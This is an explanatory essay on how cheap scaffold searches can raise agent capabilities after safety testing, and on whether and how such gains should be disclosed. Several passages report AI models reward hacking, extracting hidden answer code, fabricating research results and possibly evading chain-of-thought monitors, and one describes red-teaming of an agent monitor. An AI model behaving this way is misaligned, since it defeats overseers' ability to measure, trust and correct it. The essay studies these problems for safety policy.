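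Cheap scaffold searches have worked best on narrow, repetitive work. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, the improved agents scored lower on jobs with more varied tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.96 across seven types of job. Models that started out stronger also gained more. Someone who spends $20 improving a small model's scaffold can therefore expect an agent that is better at a narrow job, such as processing one kind of form, but not a general agent.

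The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had similarly mixed results on other tasks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on the Polyglot programming exercises, about twice the starting agent's 14.2, but the best agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent. Both benchmarks test programming, and a scaffold that transferred poorly between them would probably do worse on work unrelated to code.

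### What a small budget buys

The cost argument matters most for harmful skills. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) measured how much an attacker with little money could improve an agent at hacking puzzles without help from experts or a stronger model. The attacker had eight hours on one H100, an AI processor, which cost less than $36. On 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students, performance rose by more than 40 per cent relative to the baseline. The unmodified agent solved 58 per cent at a single try, so the improved agent would have solved more than 81 per cent.

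The baseline figure allows one try at each puzzle, whereas the improved figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of several tries succeeds. Part of the gain therefore comes from retrying. An attacker would benefit from this if they could retry as often as necessary and tell at once when an attempt had worked, but not if the first failure locked the account or alerted the defenders. Changes made to the agent in advance, which are closer to a scaffold overhang in the strict sense, used more of the budget, and the search for better scaffolds gave noisy results.

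The model was the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is far behind current models, and the puzzles are much easier than real attacks, so the study provides little evidence about what today's agents can do. But it shows that assessing one fixed agent can understate what the same model can do once someone spends $36 on it.

How much a new scaffold adds to a dangerous skill also depends on how many tries an attacker gets. Kim and colleagues found that many optimised scaffolds mainly help a model succeed the first time at tasks it could already solve in several attempts. An attacker who can retry freely already has most of that benefit, but for one who gets a single chance, such a scaffold could make a useless agent usable.

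### Reasons to expect a small gap or a slow release

A large overhang requires that nobody has found the better scaffold, and many people are looking for it. In 2024, the fellows could describe companies and hobbyists as waiting for agents to become reliable. Since then, coding agents have become commercial products, and scaffold search has become a routine research method. So most improvements should arrive in small steps, soon after they become possible.

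Lee and colleagues list ten scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.6 on a leaderboard for terminal tasks, with scores from 58.0 to 81.8 per cent. Adjacent scores differ by at most 5.4 points. That largest gap is between the top two scores, and they couldn't reproduce the top one. The list suggests that when several teams compete on a benchmark, none of them stays far ahead for long, but it has no dates, so it doesn't prove that progress was gradual.

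That reasoning is much weaker for tasks without a leaderboard. Few people publish scaffolds for attacking computer networks or for dangerous work in biology, and those who try to build them may keep the results to themselves. People search hardest where improvements earn money or recognition, so the remaining gaps are probably largest on tasks that are hard to score, unprofitable or forbidden.

Models also learn in training to do what scaffolds once made them do, as happened with chain of thought, so stronger models should have less overhang. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) seems to support that. Five strong models built scaffolds for two weaker ones. The average score rose by 0.262 for GPT-5.4-mini (from 0.488 to 0.750) and by only 0.110 for the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash (from 0.761 to 0.871). Extra rules sometimes disrupted Gemini's previously correct answers.

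But the stronger model also had less room to improve. If the gain is divided by the share of the score still missing, the results are

$$\frac{0.262}{1 - 0.488} \approx 0.51 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.110}{1 - 0.761} \approx 0.46.$$

By this measure, scaffolds removed about half of the shortfall in both cases. A harder set of tasks might have shown a similar gain for both models, or a larger one for the stronger model, as in the invented example. Training may change the overhang in new models, but it doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

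There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up suddenly after a pause in progress. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology's progress, its main input kept improving, and rapid growth followed the pause. It found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the war, while engineers continued to develop jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Few people had spent much money on fast cars in the meantime, which may be why it took so long for anyone to try a jet engine.

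The study is about what would follow a ban on AI development, and several of its reasons for doubt apply only to that case. For example, governments rarely lift a ban completely, and investors lose interest while it lasts. A scaffold overhang can build up without a ban, even while developers release better models every few months, because nobody has thought of the right idea.

Optical cables, a case that AI Impacts set aside, are a better analogy for scaffolds. Their capacity grew steadily, stalled, then caught up with its earlier trend in a burst. Most generations of cable had needed one important change, but the fourth needed three at once, and this caused the delay rather than any outside event. An agent could stall and jump in the same way if its planning, memory and tools must all improve before any of them helps. Such cases were rare in the data, and AI Impacts notes that jumps more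 often follow accelerating growth than a pause. A sudden large gain from scaffolds is therefore possible but would be unusual.

### When a safety verdict expires

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release and use the results to decide on safeguards. The tests use the scaffolds available at the time. If a better scaffold appears a year later, the conclusions may be wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

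Suppose, in the invented example, that a model that scores 70 on the 100 tasks would be dangerous. The successor scores 38, well below that threshold, so its developer releases it. After the discovery it scores 75. The test result was accurate when the developer ran the test, but the release decision depended on it staying accurate for much longer.

One remedy is a safety margin, which Davidson and colleagues call a safety buffer. The developer introduces protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one it considers hazardous, to allow for later enhancements. With a margin of 20 points, the developer would act at a score of 50, but the successor would still score too low to trigger the measures. Catching it would take a margin of 32. A margin of 37, the full size of the successor's overhang, would also catch the older model, which scores 35 and can never exceed 60. A wide margin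 therefore restricts some harmless models, and the developer can't tell which ones because nobody knows the true overhang.

The other remedy is to retest, and the evidence on transfer affects how to do it. A tester who reuses last year's scaffold may repeat the mistake in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet case and conclude that a new model is no better than the old one. Even the best public scaffold may show little improvement if it was tuned for another model. A serious retest would therefore include a new scaffold search with the model being tested, on a budget that a realistic attacker could afford. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* and the hacking study both suggest that this budget can be small.

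Wei and colleagues want testers to report how many tries and steps they give the agent, raise both until the score stops rising, and show evidence that it has. By their count, published assessments fell well short of this. OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini allowed 12 tries per task, and Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed 30. None of the assessments they reviewed, all from 2025 or earlier, let the agent's prompts, scaffold or weights improve during testing. Adding these steps makes a test cost more, and the test can still miss gains from ideas nobody has had yet.

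Developers must also decide when to retest, and policies have combined fixed schedules, triggering events and margins for later improvements in different ways. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated, even without a large increase in training compute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relied more on events, such as a significant change in how the company deploys a model. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leave a margin for improvements after the assessment. They also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, or sooner if something like access to new tools materially changes what a model can do.

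Retesting on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a new scaffold, but the retest may come almost six months late. A trigger can prompt a retest within days if the developer made the change. It works less well when the improvement comes from someone else's code repository, unless the developer watches for such improvements and tries them on its own models. Elicitation usually improves too gradually for any single step to set off a trigger, so the trigger also needs to account for the sum of small gains.

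If a retest shows that a model is riskier than expected, the developer of a closed model can quickly limit access or add safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can do little more than publish a warning. The safety margin for releasing an open-weight model therefore has to allow for every scaffold that anyone may find while copies exist, including years later, when they can run on cheaper hardware.

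## Whether finding and sharing scaffold gains early lowers risk

If an undiscovered scaffold could make existing models much more capable, safety researchers have to decide whether to look for it. Looking would give developers and governments earlier warning, but it could speed up AI development. In the summer of 2023, Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, argued for sharing more. His centre's evaluation team, which later became METR, was testing whether agents were becoming dangerous, and some people who worried about AI thought publishing the results would do harm.

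Christiano wanted the team to share its test tasks, results, and descriptions of what agents did well and badly. He accepted that this would also reveal small improvements in agent design, because these are hard to separate from the results.

### Christiano's argument

His argument makes separate claims about safety, timing and public knowledge, and a reader can accept one without the others.

The safety claim is that, at a given level of capability, an agent built from readable steps is safer than a larger model working alone. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud-computing bill. One kind of scaffold has the model write a plan, then carries out each item in a separate call. If the plan includes deleting the backups, a person or a second model can read that and stop it. A model rewarded in training for lower bills might delete the backups without writing down why. Christiano added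 that better scaffolds let people reach the same usefulness with weaker models, which are less likely to have learned to deceive. He thought agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

The timing claim is that work on agents in 2023 would reduce capability overhang and so slow progress later, when AI was more dangerous. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, easy improvements would accumulate, and a later rush of investment would release them quickly. Making some of those improvements early would leave fewer for that rush.

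The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that work on agents brings AI progress forward by one day, which costs society a day of preparation. Slower progress later gives back $c$ days. If each later day is worth $v$ present days, the net effect, in present days, is

$$cv - 1.$$

Christiano guessed that $c$ was 0.5, and had sympathy for estimates from 0 to 0.9. He put $v$ at about 2 and thought it could be much higher. Researchers would by then be able to study failures in systems close to the dangerous ones, and governments would respond more strongly to more capable AI. The last column of the table uses a value of 4 to illustrate the higher possibility:

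| Days returned later ($c$) | $v = 1$ | $v = 2$ | $v = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

At his central guesses, the gains and losses cancel exactly. With $v$ still at 2, the outcome across his range for $c$ varies from losing the whole day to gaining most of a day, so the timing claim can't settle the matter without a fairly good estimate of $c$.

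Christiano was ambivalent about speeding up agents, even after adding the safety claim. He tentatively guessed that the net effect was positive, but he would have hesitated to speed them up deliberately. He strongly discouraged others from trying to improve safety this way, partly because researchers who wanted more capable AI would find the same improvements anyway.

He was much more confident that public knowledge of capabilities helps. A developer that underestimates its model will probably protect it poorly, and governments respond to abilities they can see. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing information about capabilities at 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress. He expected little harm because the people building AI already have a good sense of what their models can do, so publishing results mostly informs everyone else. Secrecy also might not delay progress much,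 since by his account people discovered chain of thought independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release.

Christiano also considered whether 2023 models could already transform society with the right scaffold. He thought that if they could, the case for investigating would be stronger, because people who noticed the overhang could slow the development of larger models and get useful work from comparatively safe ones.

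### Replies to the argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that agents' reasoning would stay readable. He expected developers to train models end to end on complicated tasks, rewarding them for results, because this was the fastest way to get capable agents. Models would then do more of their planning internally, and their written reasoning would become a less faithful guide to it. He considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop. He still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall, so his objection was mainly to the safety claim.

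Christiano answered by predicting a widening gap between a model's immediate answers and what it could do with written reasoning or tools. He gave a 50 per cent chance that splitting a task into calls that each see only part of it would help about as much as chain of thought. He thought end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference and would still produce reasoning that at least looked understandable.

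Another reader thought the main question was what other people would have done anyway, and gave the example of ChaosGPT, an agent that someone had instructed to destroy humanity. If hobbyists are about to build such an agent, testers do little harm by carefully trying a contained version first. Building a much better one that nobody else would have tried is probably a bad idea. Many cases fall in between, because testers can't know what others will try.

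Given this reply, $c$ depends on how soon someone else would have found the scaffold. If a competitor would find it a month later, publishing it puts everyone ahead for a month and then makes little difference. Nearly all the lost time comes back, but so soon that it is worth no more than the time lost, so $c$ and $v$ are both near 1 and the net effect is about zero. If nobody else would have found the scaffold for many years, $c$ is near 0 and publishing loses nearly a full day for every day of acceleration.

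Early gains can also attract investment. Christiano thought this would partly correct itself, since a company that has already bought the available chips and hired the available researchers can't expand as quickly later. He acknowledged that others believed momentum now creates more momentum later. If they are right, $c$ is negative. At $c = -0.5$ and $v = 2$, each day of acceleration loses the equivalent of two present days instead of one.

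### The Open Philanthropy survey

Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, faced a practical version of this question in 2023 while preparing a funding programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The programme, announced in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023), would pay for both benchmarks that test agents on difficult real-world tasks and broader research on what language models could do and how they would affect the world. Open Philanthropy hoped the benchmarks would help researchers with very different views agree on whether extreme capabilities and risks were plausible soon, according to *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*.

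Cotra expected the programme to speed up AI somewhat. It might reveal commercial uses that attracted investors, or help researchers improve their models faster. She thought the benefits were larger, but worried about the unilateralist's curse. If twenty funders can each launch a harmful project, it will go ahead if just one of them overrates it. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023), she describes how she checked her judgement against other people's.

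She wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had spent several years working full-time to reduce existential risk from AI. Thirty replied, including Christiano, Habryka, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Setting aside other uses of the money, 11 judged the programme positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative, and nobody was firmly negative. Their first instincts were less settled, with 16 in favour and 11 torn.

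Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the programme, 25 of the 47 would still have supported it. The choice of people matters more than the missing replies. Cotra selected them, though she tried to include different schools of thought, and she told them in the invitation that she believed the benefits outweighed the harm. She also disclosed that she was married to Christiano, which is why his evaluation team could not apply for the money.

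Some respondents expressed more doubt in their published comments than the totals reflect. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered "no idea". He thought tests had a good chance of creating a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for responding once they revealed dangerous capabilities. He preferred to work on hard limits to capability straight away. Habryka leaned positive, provided the money went to small projects. He was comfortable with fine-tuning runs costing less than about $1 million, but not with a $5 million run to train frontier models on many games.

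The survey was about funding measurement, so it only indirectly supports releasing better scaffolds. But measurement and scaffold development are hard to separate. A later forum post, carried by the Nonlinear Library, criticises the grants for supporting agent development and points to OpenDevin, an open-source agent for software work. The post quotes Max Nadeau, who had said in a webinar on the programme that building a benchmark often takes some work on a capable agent, though he expected most of the effort to go into measurement. Testers can't avoid agent development altogether, because a poor scaffold would make them underestimate the model.

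### Readable agents after reinforcement learning

Habryka was largely right about training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train its reasoning model o1 in 2024. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written about three months after OpenAI described o1, describes using this method to raise capabilities as worrying. Its author had hoped that companies would stick to models trained mainly to predict text.

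Christiano's predictions have a mixed record. Written reasoning and tools became very important, as he expected. End-to-end training mattered far more than he expected, and through it models now learn to plan and correct errors over long sessions, work that scaffolds once had to organise. The evidence that splitting up tasks helps is weak, at least with strong models. In tests by Brilliantov and colleagues, delegating work to subagents didn't improve results.

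He now seems to have been too optimistic in hoping that reward hacking would stay minor until agents were as useful as people. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. It considered none of these estimates reliable. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledged in its technical documentation that Sol had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

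The problem affects models from more than one company. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment designed to keep the answers out of reach. Nearly every model tried to find the answers instead of solving the problems.

Reinforcement learning probably contributes to this. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs with tempting shortcuts, such as copying the right entries from a file meant for the grader instead of searching a long log. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. The two models share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero had much more reinforcement learning. Other parts of their later training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, but models with rates near zero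 took more on harder versions.

These results show that developers didn't build agents the way Christiano had in mind, with a person's judgement of acceptable steps guiding each move, but not that such agents would have been unsafe. The benchmark also somewhat supports his view that people can make an agent safer without changing the model itself. When Thaman closed off the shortcuts, for example by restricting access to files, cheating fell by 5.7 percentage points, or about 88 per cent, and the models solved as many tasks as before.

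Written reasoning still helps people catch misbehaviour, but it is incomplete. Thaman found an explicit rationale for the shortcut in 72 per cent of cases, often presented as ordinary problem-solving. *TRACE* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned the hints they exploited less than half the time. Models may have less need to write down their reasoning when a question is easy. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues, which found that models struggle to evade monitors when a task requires written reasoning.

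*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a readable, coherent explanation may skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. A person or a weaker model checking the work might follow every sentence and still miss those steps.

How developers train and design models will affect how long this kind of monitoring remains useful. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning. Training that punished suspicious thoughts could teach a model to hide them. METR therefore said it might worry more if later models appeared to misbehave much less.

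New architectures could weaken monitoring without any such pressure. A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times, so it can reason more before it writes anything. The paper on looped models cites a September 2026 experiment in which people could monitor similar models less reliably than ordinary ones, at least in one setting. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a Fortune article from the same month about reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a new, more efficient architecture. According to the article's headline, safety experts feared the method would make models harder to control.

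A scaffold remains open to inspection. Ding and colleagues could find and disable benchmark tricks because the tricks were in code and prompts. Doing so would have been much harder if the model had learned them in its weights. But reading a scaffold doesn't reveal all its effects. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, notes from ordinary software repairs made an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests.

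Christiano was comparing systems of equal capability, so even a fully readable scaffold would lower risk in the way he described only if people used it instead of a stronger model. Developers now combine better scaffolds with their strongest models, which makes the whole system more capable as well as easier to read.

### Neglect and public knowledge in 2026

Agents are no longer a neglected field, so Christiano's reasoning now gives less support to the timing claim. He expected $c$ to be positive for neglected kinds of work, where investment can still grow quickly, and negative for heavily funded ones. Additional general spending on agents today would therefore gain less time later than it would have in 2023. Publishing one more coding scaffold probably matters little either way, since someone else is likely to find something similar soon.

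Nobody can observe $c$ directly, because that would require seeing what would have happened if people had worked less on agents. There is some evidence that $v$ is above 1, since researchers in 2026 can study real cheating by capable agents, which in 2023 they mostly had to predict. However, the same cheating has made capabilities harder to measure, so some of that extra research time goes into working out what the test results mean.

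The claim about public knowledge has held up better. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes METR's graph of time horizons as "Exhibit A" for the exponential growth of AI capabilities, so public measurements have reached people outside the companies, as Christiano hoped. His estimate that the benefits are 5 to 10 times the downsides remains a guess, because nobody has measured how much those results improved precautions or how much investment they attracted. Soares's worry about false security also still applies, because a test with a weak scaffold can make a dangerous model look safe. Even a careful test may not produce a usable number, as happened with Sol.

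That is a reason to search for better scaffolds before trusting a safety test, especially for hacking and dangerous biology, where the overhang may be large. It is a weaker reason to publish them, because the benefit Christiano described comes from people knowing what a model can do, and they can often learn that from a credible test result without attackers getting the code.

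## How discovered improvements are disclosed or withheld

Someone who finds a much better scaffold could announce only that a gain exists, report its size on a test without releasing the code, explain the method, publish the finished files, or release the search program that wrote them. Each option makes the claim easier to check than the one before, and makes the scaffold easier to copy.

Whoever discovers an improvement also has to choose whom to tell and when. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, point out that an AI company can share a finding with the public, with applicants it has screened, with safety researchers or with a few named people, and can widen the circle later. They also note that a company can publish a private finding later but can't take back a published one, which favours waiting when the consequences are very uncertain.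 But if the company waits too long, attackers may find the scaffold for themselves, and a warning will then be of little use.

### How software vulnerability disclosure works

Computer security researchers face a similar decision when they find a flaw, such as one in a web browser that lets a malicious page read saved passwords. After decades of argument, they have settled on a fairly standard procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

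1. The researcher privately sends the browser's maker a description and a demonstration. If the maker doesn't answer, or if several companies use the faulty code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report on.
2. The maker reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The two sides settle when the details will become public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives a maker 90 days, and much less if attackers already use the flaw.
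4. The maker writes a patch and sends it to users, usually as an automatic update.
5. The researcher publishes the details, often after a further pause that gives people time to install the patch.

The secrecy is temporary, and it lets most users get the patch before most attackers know about the flaw. The deadline stops the maker from putting off action on the report. Publication then helps other programmers avoid the same mistake and gives the researcher credit for the work.

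This procedure also works for AI when one company runs the faulty system. METR's *Updates* list an exercise from October 2026 in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses. They knew to tell OpenAI, which owns the system and can repair it.

### Where the comparison fails

Someone who discovers a scaffold that makes models better at hacking has no single vendor to notify. The scaffold may work on models from five companies, and telling all five means giving a valuable technique to five competitors. It may also work on open-weight models whose developers have moved on to newer ones.

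There is also no flaw to patch, because a model isn't malfunctioning when it does well with a better scaffold. Nor could an update reach the copies that people have already downloaded. Protection has to come from outside the model, for example from a hospital that closes the holes in its network that an improved agent could find. A secrecy period for a browser flaw ends when the patch is ready, but the discoverer of a better scaffold would have to wait for thousands of organisations to strengthen their defences, and nobody could say when they had finished.

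Withholding a better scaffold can deprive people of a useful tool, since a scaffold that helps a model plan a long attack may also help it fix software or run experiments. Keeping the details of a browser flaw private for 90 days deprives ordinary users of almost nothing, because they have no honest use for those details. The discoverer of a scaffold may also want to sell it, which is a reason to doubt their claim that secrecy serves the public.

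Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that whether publication helps attackers or defenders depends on factors such as whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, how well each side can apply it, and whether an adequate defence exists. Disclosing software flaws often favours defence. They warned AI researchers who borrow terms from computer security not to assume the same is true of AI, because many harmful uses of AI have no equivalent of a patch.

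By this test, scaffolds for hacking are a mixed case, because defenders can run the same agent on their own code to find and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. A scaffold that makes a model better at defrauding people over the phone helps defenders much less, because they can't fix people's vulnerability to fraud the way they can fix a flaw in code.

### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

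*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes adapting the disclosure procedure used in computer security to AI capabilities that have both harmful and protective uses. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 people from government, industry, universities and civil society, and it defines three roles. A finder discovers the capability and may be the developer, a contracted tester or an unaffiliated researcher. A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, receives the reports, sorts them by urgency and passes the serious ones to defenders, who act on them. Defenders include government agencies, AI developers, companies that rent out computing power, and specialised businesses such as makers of synthetic DNA.

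A coordinator would largely solve the problem of whom to tell, since the finder would only need to report to the coordinator. The proposal also suits scaffolds well because, after a report about one model, the government could order tests of other models that use similar enhancements, to find out how widespread the capability is.

According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, defenders gain time only if malicious people don't know about the capability or can't get a system that has it. Both conditions can easily fail when a model's weights are open, because attackers already have the model and lack only the scaffold. They may be able to write one once they know it's worth trying.

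One of the proposal's two worked examples involves scaffolding. Academic biosecurity researchers test a new version of a biological design tool before its release. With a scaffold and some fine-tuning, they get it to produce plausible designs for dangerous viruses. They tell the developer, which has to inform the coordinator. If it doesn't, the researchers can. Health and defence agencies confirm the result in a laboratory. The makers of synthetic DNA then work on better screening, because their current methods look for similarity to known dangerous sequences and the tool's designs don't resemble those. Meanwhile, the agencies may ask the developer to restrict who can use the tool.

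The example assumes that a much wider group could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months, so the defenders have a deadline even if nobody leaks anything. The case is also favourable because the researchers find the capability while the developer still controls access. If they had found it a year after the tool was released as a download, the better screening would still help, but the restrictions on users would not.

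Companies and researchers have reasons not to disclose what they discover. Companies fear that an agency will leak their trade secrets. Researchers may break the law by confirming a result, for example by making a controlled substance to prove that a model's recipe works. When they have no reporting channel they trust, some announce the discovery publicly, which also alerts attackers. The proposal's main existing tool for mandatory reporting was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

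### Publication norms

AI researchers have traditionally published openly, which lets other people find mistakes, repeat the experiments and build on the results. But Wasil and colleagues argue that indiscriminate publication helps the least careful developers most, and they cite GPT-3 as a release that probably sped up the spread of similar models. They recommend that companies set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams, and that researchers fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing a paper or sharing a model.

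Another proposal is to store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories and give access in response to particular requests. The time stamp would let researchers prove later that they had a result first, which removes one motive for rushing to publish. A company that wants customers or investors to hear about the result now would still have a reason to publish immediately.

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, published six recommendations on responsible publication in 2021, including that researchers discuss the possible harms of their work, that research leaders review those harms early in a project, and that conferences set up a separate review for risky papers. For automated scaffold search, the research leaders' review has to happen before the search starts, because choosing a hacking benchmark as the evaluator is already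 a decision to produce a better hacking agent, and the search may produce one overnight.

These norms work through employers and conferences, so they only affect people who deal with one or the other. A hobbyist can post a scaffold in a public code repository without asking anyone for permission.

### What each option protects

| Option | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Anyone can check the claim, use the scaffold and prepare defences | Attackers get it on the same day, permanently |
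| Publish after a delay | Defenders get a head start, and readers can check the claim eventually | Ordinary users wait, and someone else may find it first |
| Publish results without the method | Governments and the public learn what models can do | Readers can't check the claim, and rivals learn that a search will pay off |
| Notify a few parties privately | Developers and defenders can prepare before attackers know | Recipients may leak it or profit from it, and everyone else stays unprepared |
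| Keep it secret | Nobody gets a hint | Nobody prepares, and the discoverer keeps a private advantage |

How much a delay is worth depends on how soon someone else would find the same thing. Suppose that another discovery is equally likely on any day, and that it takes $m$ days on average. If the discoverer keeps quiet for $D$ days, the chance that nobody else has found the scaffold by the end is $e^{-D/m}$, and the average head start is

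$$m\left(1 - e^{-D/m}\right).$$

If others take an average of six months to find the same improvement, it has about a 61 per cent chance of staying secret through a 90-day delay, and defenders get an average of 71 days. If the average is one month, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Defenders then get about 29 days, and even an unlimited delay would give them only 30. Christiano's example of chain of thought, which people found several times within two months, suggests that the one-month average may be more accurate for a simple trick. A complicated scaffold that took a long search to find could stay unknown for much longer.

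Secrecy also requires good security. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that agents doing research inside AI companies have insider-level access to the companies' most sensitive code, data and models. A company that keeps its best scaffold secret may therefore have to protect it from its own agents, or from someone who has compromised one of them.

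### An invented case

A student might work with an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. With the usual scaffold, the model solves 20 of 100 held-out hacking tasks. After a weekend of automated search, the student has a scaffold that lets the model solve 60.

The student should first check whether the gain is real. Extra retries or a leaked answer file could explain it, though luck can't, since the standard error of the difference is about 6 tasks. The student should give the old scaffold the same amount of compute, run both scaffolds on new tasks, and try the new one on a couple of other models. The results on other models also determine who needs to know. If the new scaffold works only on this model, few people do, but if it works on every model, every developer has an interest.

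Publishing the code immediately would give a bank's security team and a criminal the same agent on the same day. The bank has to run it, separate real flaws from false alarms, get its suppliers to write patches, and install them without breaking anything, while the criminal needs only one unpatched flaw. Defenders may benefit more in the long run, but attackers would probably have the advantage for the first few months.

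The student could publish only the two scores. Anyone who thought the model harmless would see that it isn't, and a government would learn that its last assessment is out of date. But attackers would also learn that a weekend of searching can triple the score. In the hacking study by Wei and colleagues, an attacker's total budget was under $36, so a reader who knows that a large gain exists may not need the student's method. A less specific statement, such as that the model's published assessments seem to understate its hacking ability, would reveal less but convince fewer people.

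Private notice looks better as a first step. The model's developer can't fix the downloaded copies, but it can test its next model with the new scaffold before deciding whether to release the weights. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute can check the result and try the scaffold on other models. The people who maintain widely used software can do the most, because they can run the agent on their own code. In the other worked example in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a developer reports a sharp rise in its model's hacking ability, and agencies use the model to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

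The student has a harder problem than the developer in that example, who was still training the model when the capability appeared and kept control of it. The student's model is already widely available, so there might be only a month for quiet repairs instead of a year. Anyone who receives a private notice could also leak it. It would make sense to notify a few software maintainers and one government institute first, and to set a publication date at the start so that nobody can bury the finding.

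When that date comes, the student still has to decide whether to release the code. If the scaffold combines general improvements, such as better notes and file tools, with separate instructions for attacking networks, the student could release the general part and withhold the rest. This split doesn't work if the general part produced most of the gain, which is plausible because many of the edits selected by scaffold searches are ordinary repairs. In that case, many other people are probably close to the same discovery, so keeping it secret would do little good. The case for withholding code is stronger when the method is unusual, took skill to find, and is useful mainly for attacks.

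### What researchers have done

The researchers who proposed the Auto-Enhance benchmark in 2024 thought that finding scaffold improvements would probably reduce existential risk. They promised to be mindful of responsible disclosure when publishing their findings, but didn't specify whom they would notify, how long they would wait or how large a gain would have to be before they withheld it. Their one published pilot produced nothing dangerous to withhold, but a team that starts searching without a disclosure procedure may have to devise one after it has found something dangerous.

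Xia and colleagues, a group from Google and three universities, published their RRSI method for limiting overfitting in scaffold search. Their paper gives the formulas and the rules for accepting an edit, so other researchers can test its claims. The gains on outside benchmarks were modest and came on ordinary work tasks, which makes publication an easy choice. But a search method can be applied to more tasks than a single scaffold can. Someone could run the same procedure on a benchmark for attacking networks, and the check that rejects benchmark-specific tricks would help them find an agent that also works outside the benchmark.

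Neither case provides much evidence about what people do with a large and dangerous gain. The best-documented decision to withhold something concerns a company's whole research process, of which scaffolds are one part.

### The redactions in METR's assessment

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Zvi's summary of their agreement, Anthropic gave METR access in exchange for the right to redact anything in the report. METR kept the right to say how much access it had, whether Anthropic had made redactions, and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information from METR.

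METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. According to Infobae, Anthropic said it had removed confidential data that could speed up other AI developers.

Zvi notes that the redactions removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so METR's statement that it saw no significant ones for the next 12 months has almost no supporting analysis. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's explanation of why the redactions matter. Much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR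 and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. The site is a poor source for anything but the translated text, though Infobae's account agrees with it on the main points.

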